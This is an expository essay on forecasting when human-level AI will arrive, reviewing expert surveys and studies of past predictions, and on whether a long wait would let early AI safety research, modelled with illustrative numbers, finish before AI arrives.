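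The definition of HLMI was loose, and loose definitions mostly lead to earlier dates. "Most" professions could mean 51% of them or 95%. A "typical human" would be a poor surgeon, so a machine could match one at surgery and still be useless in a hospital. Müller and Bostrom admitted that they should have specified what they meant by "most". They also set no limit on cost. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) suggested a much tighter definition, which requires a machine that can learn 95% of occupations in six months or less each, and then match the median paid worker at no more than 10,000 times the cost. Respondents using this definition would presumably have given later dates than those imagining a machine that can barely do half of all jobs.

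Most of these weaknesses made the combined dates too early, so correcting for them would have left more time for safety research. Kruel's interviews are the main reason for caution, because dangerous AI might need fewer skills than HLMI and so arrive earlier.

Agreement between the polls was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Many people at the 2011 Oxford conference had also attended the 2009 Washington conference, so the two polls partly measured the same opinions twice. Muehlhauser added that the experts' dates matched simple extrapolations of computing power surprisingly well, but that many of the experts had probably read Moravec's and Kurzweil's extrapolations before forming a view.

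### What the surveys could support

Muehlhauser and Salamon set out the research-first strategy in 2012, and other writers at the two institutes had been defending it since at least 2011. Müller and Bostrom sent their first survey invitations in November 2012 and did not approach the most-cited authors until May 2013, so their survey cannot have led these people to choose the strategy, though it could reassure them afterward. The expert polls they could have consulted in 2011 were those from Dartmouth, Washington and Oxford, and the last two had 56 respondents in total.

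In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that "one should not read too much into these expert surveys and interviews", because the samples were small and selective and, above all, because subjective opinions of this kind are unreliable. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell defended him against the charge that his case rested on the survey. They quoted his statement that it was "no part of the argument" of *Superintelligence* that a big breakthrough was near.

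Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to measure perceptions and did not expect well-founded predictions. They still thought the answers were "reason enough" to start studying what superintelligence might do to the world while there was time. They also made a more modest argument that did not depend on dates. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop, or that superintelligent machines would be good for humanity. That argument is enough to justify some research, but it does not show whether the research would be ready in time.

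The 10% date was the most useful number for judging the strategy, because an early arrival could defeat it. All four groups put that date between 2020 and 2024, although their 90% dates were up to 28 years apart. The close agreement may be weak evidence, because Muehlhauser suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it ten to fifty years away, since a sooner date seems unreasonable when nobody can see a path to it and a later one seems overconfident. The combined answers roughly fit that pattern, with the 10% date about ten years away when people answered and the 50% date a little under thirty.

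Muehlhauser thought that only the survey of the most-cited authors both targeted AI scientists in general and chose them by an objective rule. He counted it as some evidence against a very long wait, because the experts did not agree that HLMI was at least a century away. But he still answered the question in his title with "Very little", and his 70% interval for the time remaining ran from 10 to 120 years. Yudkowsky's and Shulman's medians both fall within that interval, so the surveys had done little to settle their disagreement.

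## What did studies of past AI predictions show?

The surveys recorded what experts believed around 2012, but nobody could yet check those beliefs. People had been predicting AI since 1950, and some of their dates had already passed, so Stuart Armstrong of the Oxford institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute studied the old predictions. Their best-known result, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, came from a spreadsheet error. The error did not overturn their finding that the predicted dates were scattered over more than a century.

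### From 257 predictions to 95 dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, started from 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from the literature for the Singularity Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

The dates came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down. If someone named the year for a 50% chance, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median expert's. A few people had predicted only partial AI, or only superintelligence, and he left their dates as they were. He also had to interpret phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that someone who expects AI "in about 100 years" and someone who expects it "within about 100 years" probably don't disagree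 by fifty years, but this method can put them that far apart.

Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor before they plotted any. Research on expertise suggests that experts do well at tasks that repeat, can be broken into parts, and give quick feedback. People who predict when human-level AI will arrive usually get no feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala also thought it mattered whether AI needed only "grind", meaning hard work and money, or also new ideas. People can estimate fairly well how long grind will take. Even video games, which take a lot of creative work, are usually late but not absurdly late. New ideas are much harder to predict, and the pair's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. They thought AI might be even harder to predict, because the hypothesis was at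 least clearly stated, while nobody knew which new ideas AI would need.

The 95 predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the number of years they had given until AI followed much the same distribution. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions looked just like non-expert ones and like past failures.

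They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the law held, older people would also predict much shorter waits, but AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017).

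### The spreadsheet error

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Their public spreadsheet recorded how each person had arrived at a date, but not who was an expert. One of the methods listed was "expert authority", and it applied to 62 predictions, exactly the number of supposed experts.

The label seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who offered an argument would have counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was among the non-experts, while Brad Darrach, who had written about AI for *Life* magazine, was among the experts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala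 and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had already repeated the finding by the time Grace noticed the problem.

AI Impacts had sorted the predictors by what they worked on, and Armstrong used these groups for a new breakdown. The table combines his breakdown with AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
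|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The groups clearly differ, although the last column includes only six futurists and six others. AI researchers outside AGI expected a longer wait than the futurists did and a shorter one than the others, who were mostly not specialists of any kind. This removes the original reason for thinking that the researchers' expertise made no difference, though it doesn't show that they were right.

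AI Impacts also cleaned the dataset, leaving 65 predictions. It removed duplicates, survey results, entries collected in a biased way and repeated predictions by one person within ten years, and it added some missing predictions. Armstrong had recorded a single year for each prediction. AI Impacts instead recorded when each statement implied that AI was more likely than not to exist, when it implied that AI was more likely not to exist, or both. The median dates were 2037 and 2033 respectively. Armstrong's method gave a median of 2030 both before and after the cleaning, so the typical date did not depend much on the method.

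The preference for dates about twenty years away partly remained. Armstrong still found that every group except the miscellaneous one favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though he called the data "incredibly sparse". In the cleaned dataset, predictions made before and after 2000 also seemed to place AI similarly far in the future. This is only weak evidence that the predicted date keeps receding, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another and had little time to change.

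The sample was also narrow. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the cleaned predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and the people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of those futurists, and his institute had paid for the search. Muehlhauser thought that searchers who knew the machine-learning community better might have found quite different predictions. The dataset therefore reflects what people near these institutes had read more than what AI researchers in general had believed.

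### Did early experts always expect AI too soon?

The early predictions that people remember were too optimistic. In 1962 Good guessed that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years. All six predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned dataset gave a shorter wait for AI than the dataset's median of thirty years. AI Impacts put the probability of this happening by chance at 1.6%.

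Muehlhauser checked the original texts and found that people often exaggerate the hype of this period. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, service jobs and kinds of problem solving. Darrach's 1970 article in *Life* quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

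A poll from 1972 gives a better idea of what ordinary researchers expected. The AI researcher Donald Michie published it in 1973, though according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* it is unclear whether he ran it. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Sixty-three answered a question about when computers would reach adult human intelligence:

| Time until adult human level | Answers |
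|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 |
| 10 years | 1 |
| 20 years | 16 |
| 50 years | 20 |
| More than 50 years | 26 |

The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost all later surveys gave a shorter wait, of thirty to forty years. The choices were widely spaced, so someone who expected AI in 35 years might have picked fifty. Even so, only 17 of the 63 respondents chose twenty years or less, so almost three-quarters of the answers could still have been right when Grace wrote.

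The original dataset counted the whole poll as one prediction, but the poll had more than five times as many respondents as the dataset had other predictions from before 1980. The poll is strong evidence against the belief that early experts as a group always thought AI was close. Some of the most prominent experts did think so, and they were the ones people quoted.

Sotala had drawn a similar lesson three years before the correction to his own study. In *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* (2013), which Armstrong posted for him, Sotala compared Michie's poll with the rest of the predictions and found the poll much more pessimistic. He took this as some evidence that mainstream experts expect AI later than people who volunteer predictions, but admitted that it was a single data point.

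After about 1973, few experts seem to have suggested that human-level AI might come within a few decades. The search for the dataset found only three individual predictions made between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. A second wave of excitement came in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thought it was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured specialists' knowledge of a narrow task. If experts had habitually predicted AI in twenty years, there should have been many more predictions in those two decades.

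It would have been hard to tell at the time which early forecasters to trust. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, written by leading scientists in the new field, with the criticisms of Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom many of those scientists disliked. Armstrong's team thought the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure, but Dreyfus turned out to be right about much more.

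### What Muehlhauser concluded about experts, hardware and software

Luke Muehlhauser's *When Will AI Be Created?* came out in May 2013, in a week when several journalists were writing about AI. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* expected machines as smart as people by 2040, and Muehlhauser noted that writers at *Forbes* and *The Economist* roughly agreed. He reviewed the possible ways of estimating such a date and found problems with all of them.

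His doubts about experts came from research on expertise, so the spreadsheet error did not affect his main argument. He doubted forecasts based on hardware trends because AI also needs software, which seemed to be the main obstacle. Forecasters could try to extrapolate software progress, but according to the summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, he thought it often comes unevenly and is hard to measure well. He did think people could improve their forecasts by making them quantitative, combining many of them, breaking the problem into simpler parts and naming events that would show which way things were going.

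In his 2015 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser put very little weight on hardware. Estimates of how much computation the brain does differed by many orders of magnitude. By one method, associated with Moravec, a computer equal to the brain already cost about $3 an hour, while another estimate put the key date between 2042 and 2087. Better algorithms can also make up for slower machines, and faster machines for worse algorithms. He pointed out that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot that found its own food and helped to build a hive. Forecasters who allowed extra time for software seemed to be guessing how much to add.

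A thorough 2012 study of old technology forecasts, by Mullins, suggested that extrapolating measured trends usually works better than asking experts. That method was hard to apply to AI, because the trend people could measure was computing power, which left out most of what they needed to know.

The 2013 review also listed events that could upset any forecast, such as the end of Moore's law, the collapse of society, the discovery of how the brain's algorithms work, or a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI. Two years later, Muehlhauser thought the incentives might be reaching that point. He cited Stuart Russell, who argued that several applications had become good enough to make money, so even small improvements were now worth large investments. Russell estimated that industry had probably put more into AI in five years than governments had since the field began.

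Muehlhauser could seldom find out why two forecasters disagreed, because almost nobody described their reasoning in enough detail to show which step was in dispute. When he did persuade someone to change their mind about one step, such as how much past failures should count, they rarely changed their predicted date. He suspected that the reasons people gave had little to do with the dates they predicted, and that this might be true of his own.

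### Tossing a coin every year

Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's 2012 chapter describes a way to forecast AI from the past without relying on anyone's judgement. In their model, a coin toss in each year since 1956 decides whether AI arrives that year, and nobody knows how the coin is weighted. Fifty-six years without AI make some weightings very unlikely. If AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the chance of 56 years without it would be 0.3%. At 1% a year, the chance would be 57%.

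The model can also produce dates, though the ones that follow are an extension and do not come from the chapter. Call the yearly chance $p$, and suppose that in 1956 every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After 56 years without AI, the chance of going another $n$ years without it is

$$P(\text{no AI for } n \text{ more years})=\frac{\int_0^1(1-p)^{56+n}\,dp}{\int_0^1(1-p)^{56}\,dp}=\frac{57}{57+n}.$$

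Counting from 2012, this gives a 10% chance of AI by about 2018, a 50% chance by about 2069 and a 90% chance by about 2525. For the same probabilities, the experts in the 2012–13 survey gave median dates of 2022, 2040 and 2075. The coin's dates are spread much more widely, so someone who knew only how long the field had existed should have been much less certain than the experts were about when AI would arrive.

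These dates depend heavily on the starting assumption. If every value of $p$ was equally likely in 1956, then AI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year, which nobody believed. If low values of $p$ were instead more likely, with a density proportional to $(1-p)^{98}$, then the first year had a 1% chance. The 57 in the formula becomes 155, the 10% date moves to about 2029 and the 50% date to about 2167. An assumption made before considering any evidence therefore moves the median by almost a century. The model also treats a year with a handful of researchers the same as a year with thousands.

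The rule is still useful for thinking about predicted dates that keep moving back. Under the first assumption, the number of years until the median date is always the field's age plus one. In 1972 the median would have been 1989, decades earlier than the median answer in Michie's poll. A forecaster who followed this rule would postpone the date every year and reason correctly each time. People who keep postponing their predictions may be learning from the years that pass, so the postponement alone doesn't show that they are biased. Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI* later used a similar starting point, a forecast from basic facts such as how many years people have been trying.

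### Wider or later?

A poor record of prediction is a reason to be less certain, and so to give more probability to both early and late dates. The known failures all predicted AI too early, but that isn't a reason to expect AI later. AI had not arrived by 2012, so only predictions that were too early could have failed by then. A 1980 prediction that AI would come in 2100 might have been wrong by many decades, but nobody could have shown it.

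Two better reasons to move a forecast later are the time that has passed without AI, which the coin model takes into account, and a bias whose direction and rough size someone has measured. AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, presumably because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. A similar bias probably explains part of the two-decade gap between AGI researchers and the rest of the field. These reasons justify moving an enthusiast's date ten or twenty years later, but they don't justify ignoring the early part of the distribution.

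Someone who mistook a reason for uncertainty for a reason to expect delay would have thought the research-first strategy safer than it was. The invented forecaster gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, 40% from then to 2040 and 50% afterward. Safety research was 5%, 30% and 80% likely to be ready in those periods, so the chance of success was 52.5%. Moving the forecast later, to 5%, 30% and 65%, raises that chance to about 61%. Widening the forecast around the same median, to 20%, 30% and 50%, lowers it to 50%. If the late arrivals are now late enough that safety research is 85% likely to be ready, the chance stays at 52.5%.

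Forecasters could also underestimate progress. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that hardly anyone, including most AI experts, had predicted how far neural networks would advance from about 2012 onward. That advance was beginning while Armstrong, Sotala and Muehlhauser were studying earlier failed predictions.

All three treated the record as a reason for uncertainty. Armstrong and Sotala ended by calling for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" of any predicted date, and Muehlhauser thought it was as unjustified to be confident that AI was far off as to be confident that it was near. None of them used the failures to argue that safety research could wait. Others did take the failures as a sign that AI would come later. Muehlhauser and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy had encountered the view that past hype was a reason to think current forecasts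 were too optimistic, and he studied the old predictions partly to test it.

People had put off work on the risks long before anyone collected failed predictions. Powell (2023) describes a 1972 conference at Lake Como where ten researchers, including Michie and the AI pioneer John McCarthy, discussed the social effects of machine intelligence. They predicted risks but put off any action until machines were more capable. Powell argues that it was disingenuous of them to say it was "too early". In the poll that Michie published in 1973, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Both the conference and the poll came before the dates that Good and Simon had predicted, 1978 and 1980.

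## How was a long wait supposed to let safety research catch up?

Postponing safety research is reasonable if AI is far enough away. In *AI timelines and strategies* (2015), the mathematician Sarah Constantin, writing as a guest of AI Impacts, supposed that a program of basic safety research takes 10 to 20 years. On that assumption, starting right away is nearly pointless if AI is 10 years away, sensible if it is around 50 years away, and unnecessary if it is more than 100 years away.

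Her three cases treat the date of AI as known. Interpolating between the medians of the 2012–13 survey gives a 17% chance that AI would arrive before a ten-year program begun in 2015 could finish, and a 39% chance if the program took twenty years.

A long wait also gives AI developers more time, so the wait alone does not help safety research catch up. In June 2013 Yudkowsky asked LessWrong's readers, in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, whether a slower economy would improve the odds for Friendly AI. Wei Dai, a programmer, answered with an example in which dangerous AI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AI takes 2,000, and people now do 10 units a year on the first and 1 on the second. Dangerous AI arrives in 100 years if neither effort grows, and in about 35 if both grow by 5% a year.

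Wei Dai preferred the slower case because it left more time for something to change. Without a change, safety research in this example always gets a tenth as much work as AI does, so it has completed 100 of its 2,000 units when dangerous AI arrives, whether that takes 35 years or 100. The early writers hoped to improve this ratio. They thought that a tiny field could grow faster than a large one, that safety research needed years more than it needed people, that AI might go through slumps, and that their ideas would have time to reach whoever built AI.

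### A tiny field can grow quickly

A field of ten people can double by hiring ten more, but AI was already far too large to grow that quickly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, counted 7,125 organizations in AI around 2014 in its *Presentation on AI Risk Status*. It put the growth in publications at 50% over five years, or a little over 8% a year. If AI research grew at that rate and safety research grew by 15% a year, the size of safety research relative to AI research would double about every twelve years. But the institute also noted a large recent influx of corporate money, so AI may have been growing faster than its publications.

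MIRI (2015) described its core goal since early 2013 as helping to create a new research field for the technical problems of getting good outcomes from advanced AI. Yudkowsky also expected the wider movement of people interested in rational thinking and effective charity to help this field grow, and he told Wei Dai that the movement was growing faster than the economy. Another commenter, owencb, thought this might be the strongest single argument that economic growth was bad, since it would bring AI closer while the movement was still small. The argument fails if a richer economy makes the movement grow correspondingly faster, and owencb did not know how to measure that.

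Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford institute, compared different kinds of early work in his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Money left in a bank or the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, while an hour spent early on recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work, because some recruits would recruit others. Ord expected this growth to level off once the movement had reached the people easiest to interest. He also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

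### Research that has to happen in order

Some research is serial, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so it needs calendar time and adding people can't speed it up much. Ord compared it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they can start the next.

Yudkowsky thought that if people failed to build Friendly AI, the most likely reason would be that it required a long chain of discoveries, especially to explain how an AI could improve itself without changing its goals. Dangerous AI seemed easier to assemble from many separately developed pieces, and it could make more use of raw computing power. He therefore expected extra people and money to speed up dangerous AI more than safe AI, and extra years to help safe AI. He wished the deadline were 2055 instead of 2035. He did not propose deliberately slowing the economy, which he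 thought would have very little effect and could be risky.

In MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, Muehlhauser uses the history of causal inference as an example of research in successive stages. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that people can sometimes infer causes from data without doing an experiment. Engineers then wrote software that makes these inferences in seconds. Muehlhauser thought people were fairly good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics without leaving anything out. The example supports the claim that the order matters, but if the philosophical stage of safety research took even one century, Shulman's median of 2083 would have been too early.

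Wei Dai also thought that getting the right goals into the AI, a philosophical problem, was harder than stable self-improvement, which worried Yudkowsky more. He saw self-improvement as a technical problem, and there was plenty of technical talent that safety researchers might eventually recruit. He saw much less untapped talent in philosophy. If he was right, a growing field would have run short of the philosophers it needed most.

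Katja Grace disagreed with Yudkowsky about what growth does to serial work. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, she argued that if the economy grows but the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One researcher can then do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people, each starting out ignorant. Robotic cars and better coffee lids give researchers more hours for everything else, so growth is in a sense like slowing down time. The argument works for the hours researchers lose to traffic but less well for the thinking itself, and Grace allowed that it would weaken if growth sped up most activities but left thinking as slow as before.

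Economic growth was also only loosely tied to AI progress. Yudkowsky agreed with a commenter called Kawoomba that research is a small part of the economy, so something like a cold war between America and China could slow growth while speeding up military technology.

Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop MIRI's probabilistic logic, thought Yudkowsky's argument needed too many things to be true at once. The future would have to depend mainly on whether AI was friendly, and AI would have to arrive fairly soon, with relevant work already under way. The outcome would have to depend on a theory of stable goals, and progress on that theory would have to be limited mainly by steps that must be done in sequence. A small boost to the economy would also have to make AI research noticeably more parallel. Christiano gave each of these five conditions at most a 50% chance, and all of them together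 less than 1%.

Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by splitting one route to it into many steps and leaving out the other routes. He thought a long enough list could make even the moon landing look impossible, and he considered some of Christiano's 50% steps about 90% likely. This is a fair warning about method, but Christiano also separately objected that economic growth speeds up education and good decision-making without speeding up wars and accidents to the same extent. A longer wait for AI would mean more years in which wars and accidents could happen.

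The claim about serial work matters more to the research-first strategy than the disagreement over economic growth does, and it can be true even if growth turns out to be good. Ord thought a long chain of research might justify an early start, but he was less certain about this factor than about any of his others. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, whereas Yudkowsky's argument required decades.

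### Slumps in AI and the students of 2050

AI had been through several booms since the 1960s, about 15 years apart by Constantin's count. Each relied on a few techniques that ran into limits, and funding then collapsed in an "AI winter." If AI was still many decades away, she expected at least one more winter before it arrived. A winter would be particularly good for safety if AI research stopped while safety research continued.

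It is less clear whether safety research would have continued through a slump. Constantin noted that little remains after a boom, because companies and skilled people disperse when the funding ends. A safety institute could lose its funding and staff in the same way, since donors who worry about AI because of its progress may stop worrying when the progress stops. But mathematical research is cheap, and a few loyal donors could have supported the two small institutes until the slump ended.

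A long wait also meant that nobody knew who would build AI. Constantin expected the builder to be an institution that did not exist yet, and thought the important decisions might fall to people who were not yet born. She illustrated how hard it would be to influence them by imagining someone in 1965 lobbying the companies of the day to shape the AI of 2015. Textbooks seemed more promising, because if AI safety theory became part of ordinary computer science, the students of 2050 would learn it before they built AI.

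For this to work, researchers had to produce the theory early enough for students to learn it and then grow up. A theory that reaches textbooks in 2035 might influence the leaders of AI projects in 2055. The strategy's deadline was therefore well before AI arrived, unless researchers could give their results directly to the people building it.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky doubted that MIRI could approach "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. He thought the builders would have had to work with safety in mind from the start. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, thought that the more technical work safety researchers had done, the later in a project they could add it. With less done, they would have to persuade the builders earlier. On Steinhardt's view, a long wait gives time for the research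 and makes the result easier to adopt.

### Recruit first, research later

Ord concluded from the survey's median dates that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years off. He thought that if AI was decades away, most technical safety research should wait, which was awkward for a research-first strategy.

Ord thought people are "nearsighted" about what will be useful that far in advance. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may later learn that another part of the problem mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better approach. Later researchers will also have better tools. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or on choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much.

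He made exceptions for early research that was needed to find out whether the risk was real, to give the subject academic credibility, and to keep donors and recruits interested. These are reasons to do research for its effect on the field, and they fit MIRI's aim of creating a field. Muehlhauser gave similar reasons in the 2013 conversation, saying that technical work attracted stronger thinkers than strategy research did and got more attention from universities.

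After writing the essay, Ord added an argument for early technical work that his colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt had pointed out. If AI came unexpectedly soon, few people would have worked on safety by then, so each extra year of research would count for more. Early research is therefore a hedge against AI arriving soon.

### A worked example

A small model can show how a growing field and an uncertain date fit together. Its inputs are invented. Suppose that 10 people were doing safety research in 2012, that the field grows continuously at 15% a year, and that the problem takes 3,000 researcher-years to solve. After $T$ years the field has completed

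$$W(T)=\frac{10\,(e^{0.15T}-1)}{0.15}$$

researcher-years. This reaches 3,000 after about 25.5 years, in 2037, when the field has 460 people.

If we estimate the date of AI by interpolating linearly between the survey's medians, counted in years from 2012, safety research has about a 56% probability of finishing first. If every waiting time is half as long, the probability falls to about 24%.

Now suppose that a donor could double the field at the start, from 10 people to 20.

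| Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI | Safety first, starting with 10 people | Safety first, starting with 20 people | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 28 and 63 (survey) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 10.0 points |
| 5, 14 and 31.5 (halved) | 23.7% | 33.9% | 10.2 points |
| 2.5, 7 and 15.75 (quartered) | 1.7% | 3.8% | 2.1 points |

The survey does not give the distribution after the 90% date, so the last row assumes that AI's yearly chance of arriving stays at its average for the period between the 50% and 90% dates.

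Halving the waits cuts the chance of success by more than half but leaves the donor's gain almost unchanged. Doubling the field brings the finishing date forward by about four and a half years, from 2037 to 2033. The extra people change the outcome only if AI arrives between those two dates. If $f_A(S)$ is the probability of AI arriving per year around the finishing date $S$, and $\Delta S$ is the number of years saved, then the gain is roughly

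$$\Delta P\approx f_A(S)\,\Delta S.$$

With the survey's dates, AI has a 2.2% chance of arriving in each year around 2035. Halving the waits squeezes the distribution into half the time, which doubles its density, but also moves the median to 2026, so the years around 2035 fall in the thinner, later part. The two effects nearly cancel, and the chance per year becomes 2.3%. The close match is a coincidence of these numbers, but in general the value of extra work depends on how likely AI is to arrive near the finishing date, not on the median.

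If each wait is cut to a quarter of its length, AI has a 90% chance of arriving by late 2027, years before even the larger field could finish its research. The extra researchers therefore do little to raise the chance of finishing before AI arrives.

Faster growth helps slightly more than a larger start. Raising the growth rate from 15% to 20% a year brings the finish forward to 2032 and adds 11 points using the survey's dates. This supports Ord's preference for recruiting, as long as AI arrives late enough for the growth to make a difference.

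### What could go wrong with the extra time

In the model, researcher-years are interchangeable, which Yudkowsky denied. Because the field grows exponentially, it does half of its 3,000 researcher-years in the last four and a half years. If the work is a long series of discoveries that each depend on the one before, 400 people can't do half of it that quickly. Growth and serial research are both reasons to want a long wait, but the more serial the work is, the less a large workforce near the end can help.

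The amount of work needed was also unknown. Under the survey's dates, safety research has an 87% chance of finishing first if the problem takes 300 researcher-years, and a 35% chance if it takes 30,000. This range is fairly narrow because the field grows exponentially and needs only about 15 more years to do ten times as much work. But if growth is 5% a year, even the 3,000 researcher-years take 55 years, and the chance of finishing first is 19%. Nobody in 2012 could have said which of these cases was closest to the truth. Cotton-Barratt gave building a superintelligence as an example of a problem whose difficulty is unknown, along with building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture about prime numbers.

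The result for short timelines changes if the difficulty of the problem is unknown. Suppose the work needed could be anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Doubling the work done by the time AI arrives then adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, however soon AI comes, unless it comes so late that the work is already finished. A donor with this uncertainty would have had less reason to give up when AI seemed close.

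The example also treats unfinished research as worthless. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes nearly the opposite view, guessing that each year of research lowers the risk from AI by about one percentage point. At that rate, eliminating a starting risk of 50% would take about 50 years. An extra year of research would then help even if AI arrived long before the work was finished. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since a half-finished theory of safe self-improvement might be useless, while a better way to test an AI could help immediately.

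Capabilities research also uses the extra time. A forecast of when AI will arrive already accounts for the work developers will do before then, so the model doesn't need to count it again. But calendar years are a poor measure of that work. In a January 2014 post on the size of the AI field, MIRI considered funding, the number and quality of researchers, and computing power more relevant to progress than years. If investors put much more money into AI, an expected thirty-year wait could shrink to fifteen, and safety research that had to be done in sequence could not make up the lost time by hiring more people.

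As computers get cheaper over time, more groups can also afford to try building AI, including some with no money for a safety team. The 2022 paper counts this as a drawback of waiting, because more competitors make a reckless race more likely and agreement harder. After a long wait, safety researchers might have better answers, but they would also have many more people to convince. The paper puts the risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats in the meantime at about 0.003 points a year, far less than the one point gained from research. The risk from other new technologies, such as engineered pandemics, could be as large over the century as the risk from AI.

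The hardest objection to the strategy is that some safety research may need AI designs that do not exist yet. That research could only be done between the arrival of the right design and the arrival of dangerous AI, and this period could be short even if AI is 70 years away.

MIRI (2014) argued that people had prepared for distant technologies before. Computer scientists studied covert channels, hidden ways to leak information from a secure system, decades before anyone saw one in use. Cryptographers were already working on defences against quantum computers that nobody had built. MIRI's own research used abstract mathematical models of an intelligent agent, which it thought would probably apply to many kinds of software. It admitted it did not know whether early safety work would be as productive as the study of covert channels.

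In the 2013 conversation, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, asked whether a Friendly AI could include a visual system of the sort Google might build within 10 or 20 years. Such a system would use statistical methods, like neural networks, that nobody fully understands from the inside. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" with statistical learning for perception, at the power such systems had then, but much more nervous about systems that chose actions or changed their own code. Amodei doubted that builders had to design every part for safety from the lowest level.

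The following year, MIRI's research agenda still placed little emphasis on deep learning (training neural networks with many layers), according to AI Impacts. Deep learning became the basis of the leading AI systems. This is evidence that a research program begun decades early can miss the design that matters, though MIRI's more abstract results did not depend on a particular design.

In the worked example, such a mistake causes little delay. The field completes only about 230 of its 3,000 researcher-years in the first ten years, so losing all of them would delay the finish by about six months. The early researchers matter mostly because the later field grows from them. If the research is serial, the delay is much longer, because ten years spent on the wrong chain of discoveries may delay the right chain by ten years.

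### Where does extra effort count most?

Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that an extra year of safety work could achieve more if there was less time before AI arrived. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. He considered the later case more likely, but many more people would have time to work on it, so one more person would make less difference. It was also easier to see what would help in the early case.

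His first model multiplies three ratios, each comparing the early case with the later one. $p$ is the probability of the case, $n$ is how relevant today's work would be to it, and $r$ is the total work that the problem would receive:

$$\frac{\text{value of work on early AI}}{\text{value of work on later AI}}=\frac{p_{\text{early}}}{p_{\text{later}}}\times\frac{n_{\text{early}}}{n_{\text{later}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{later}}}{r_{\text{early}}}.$$

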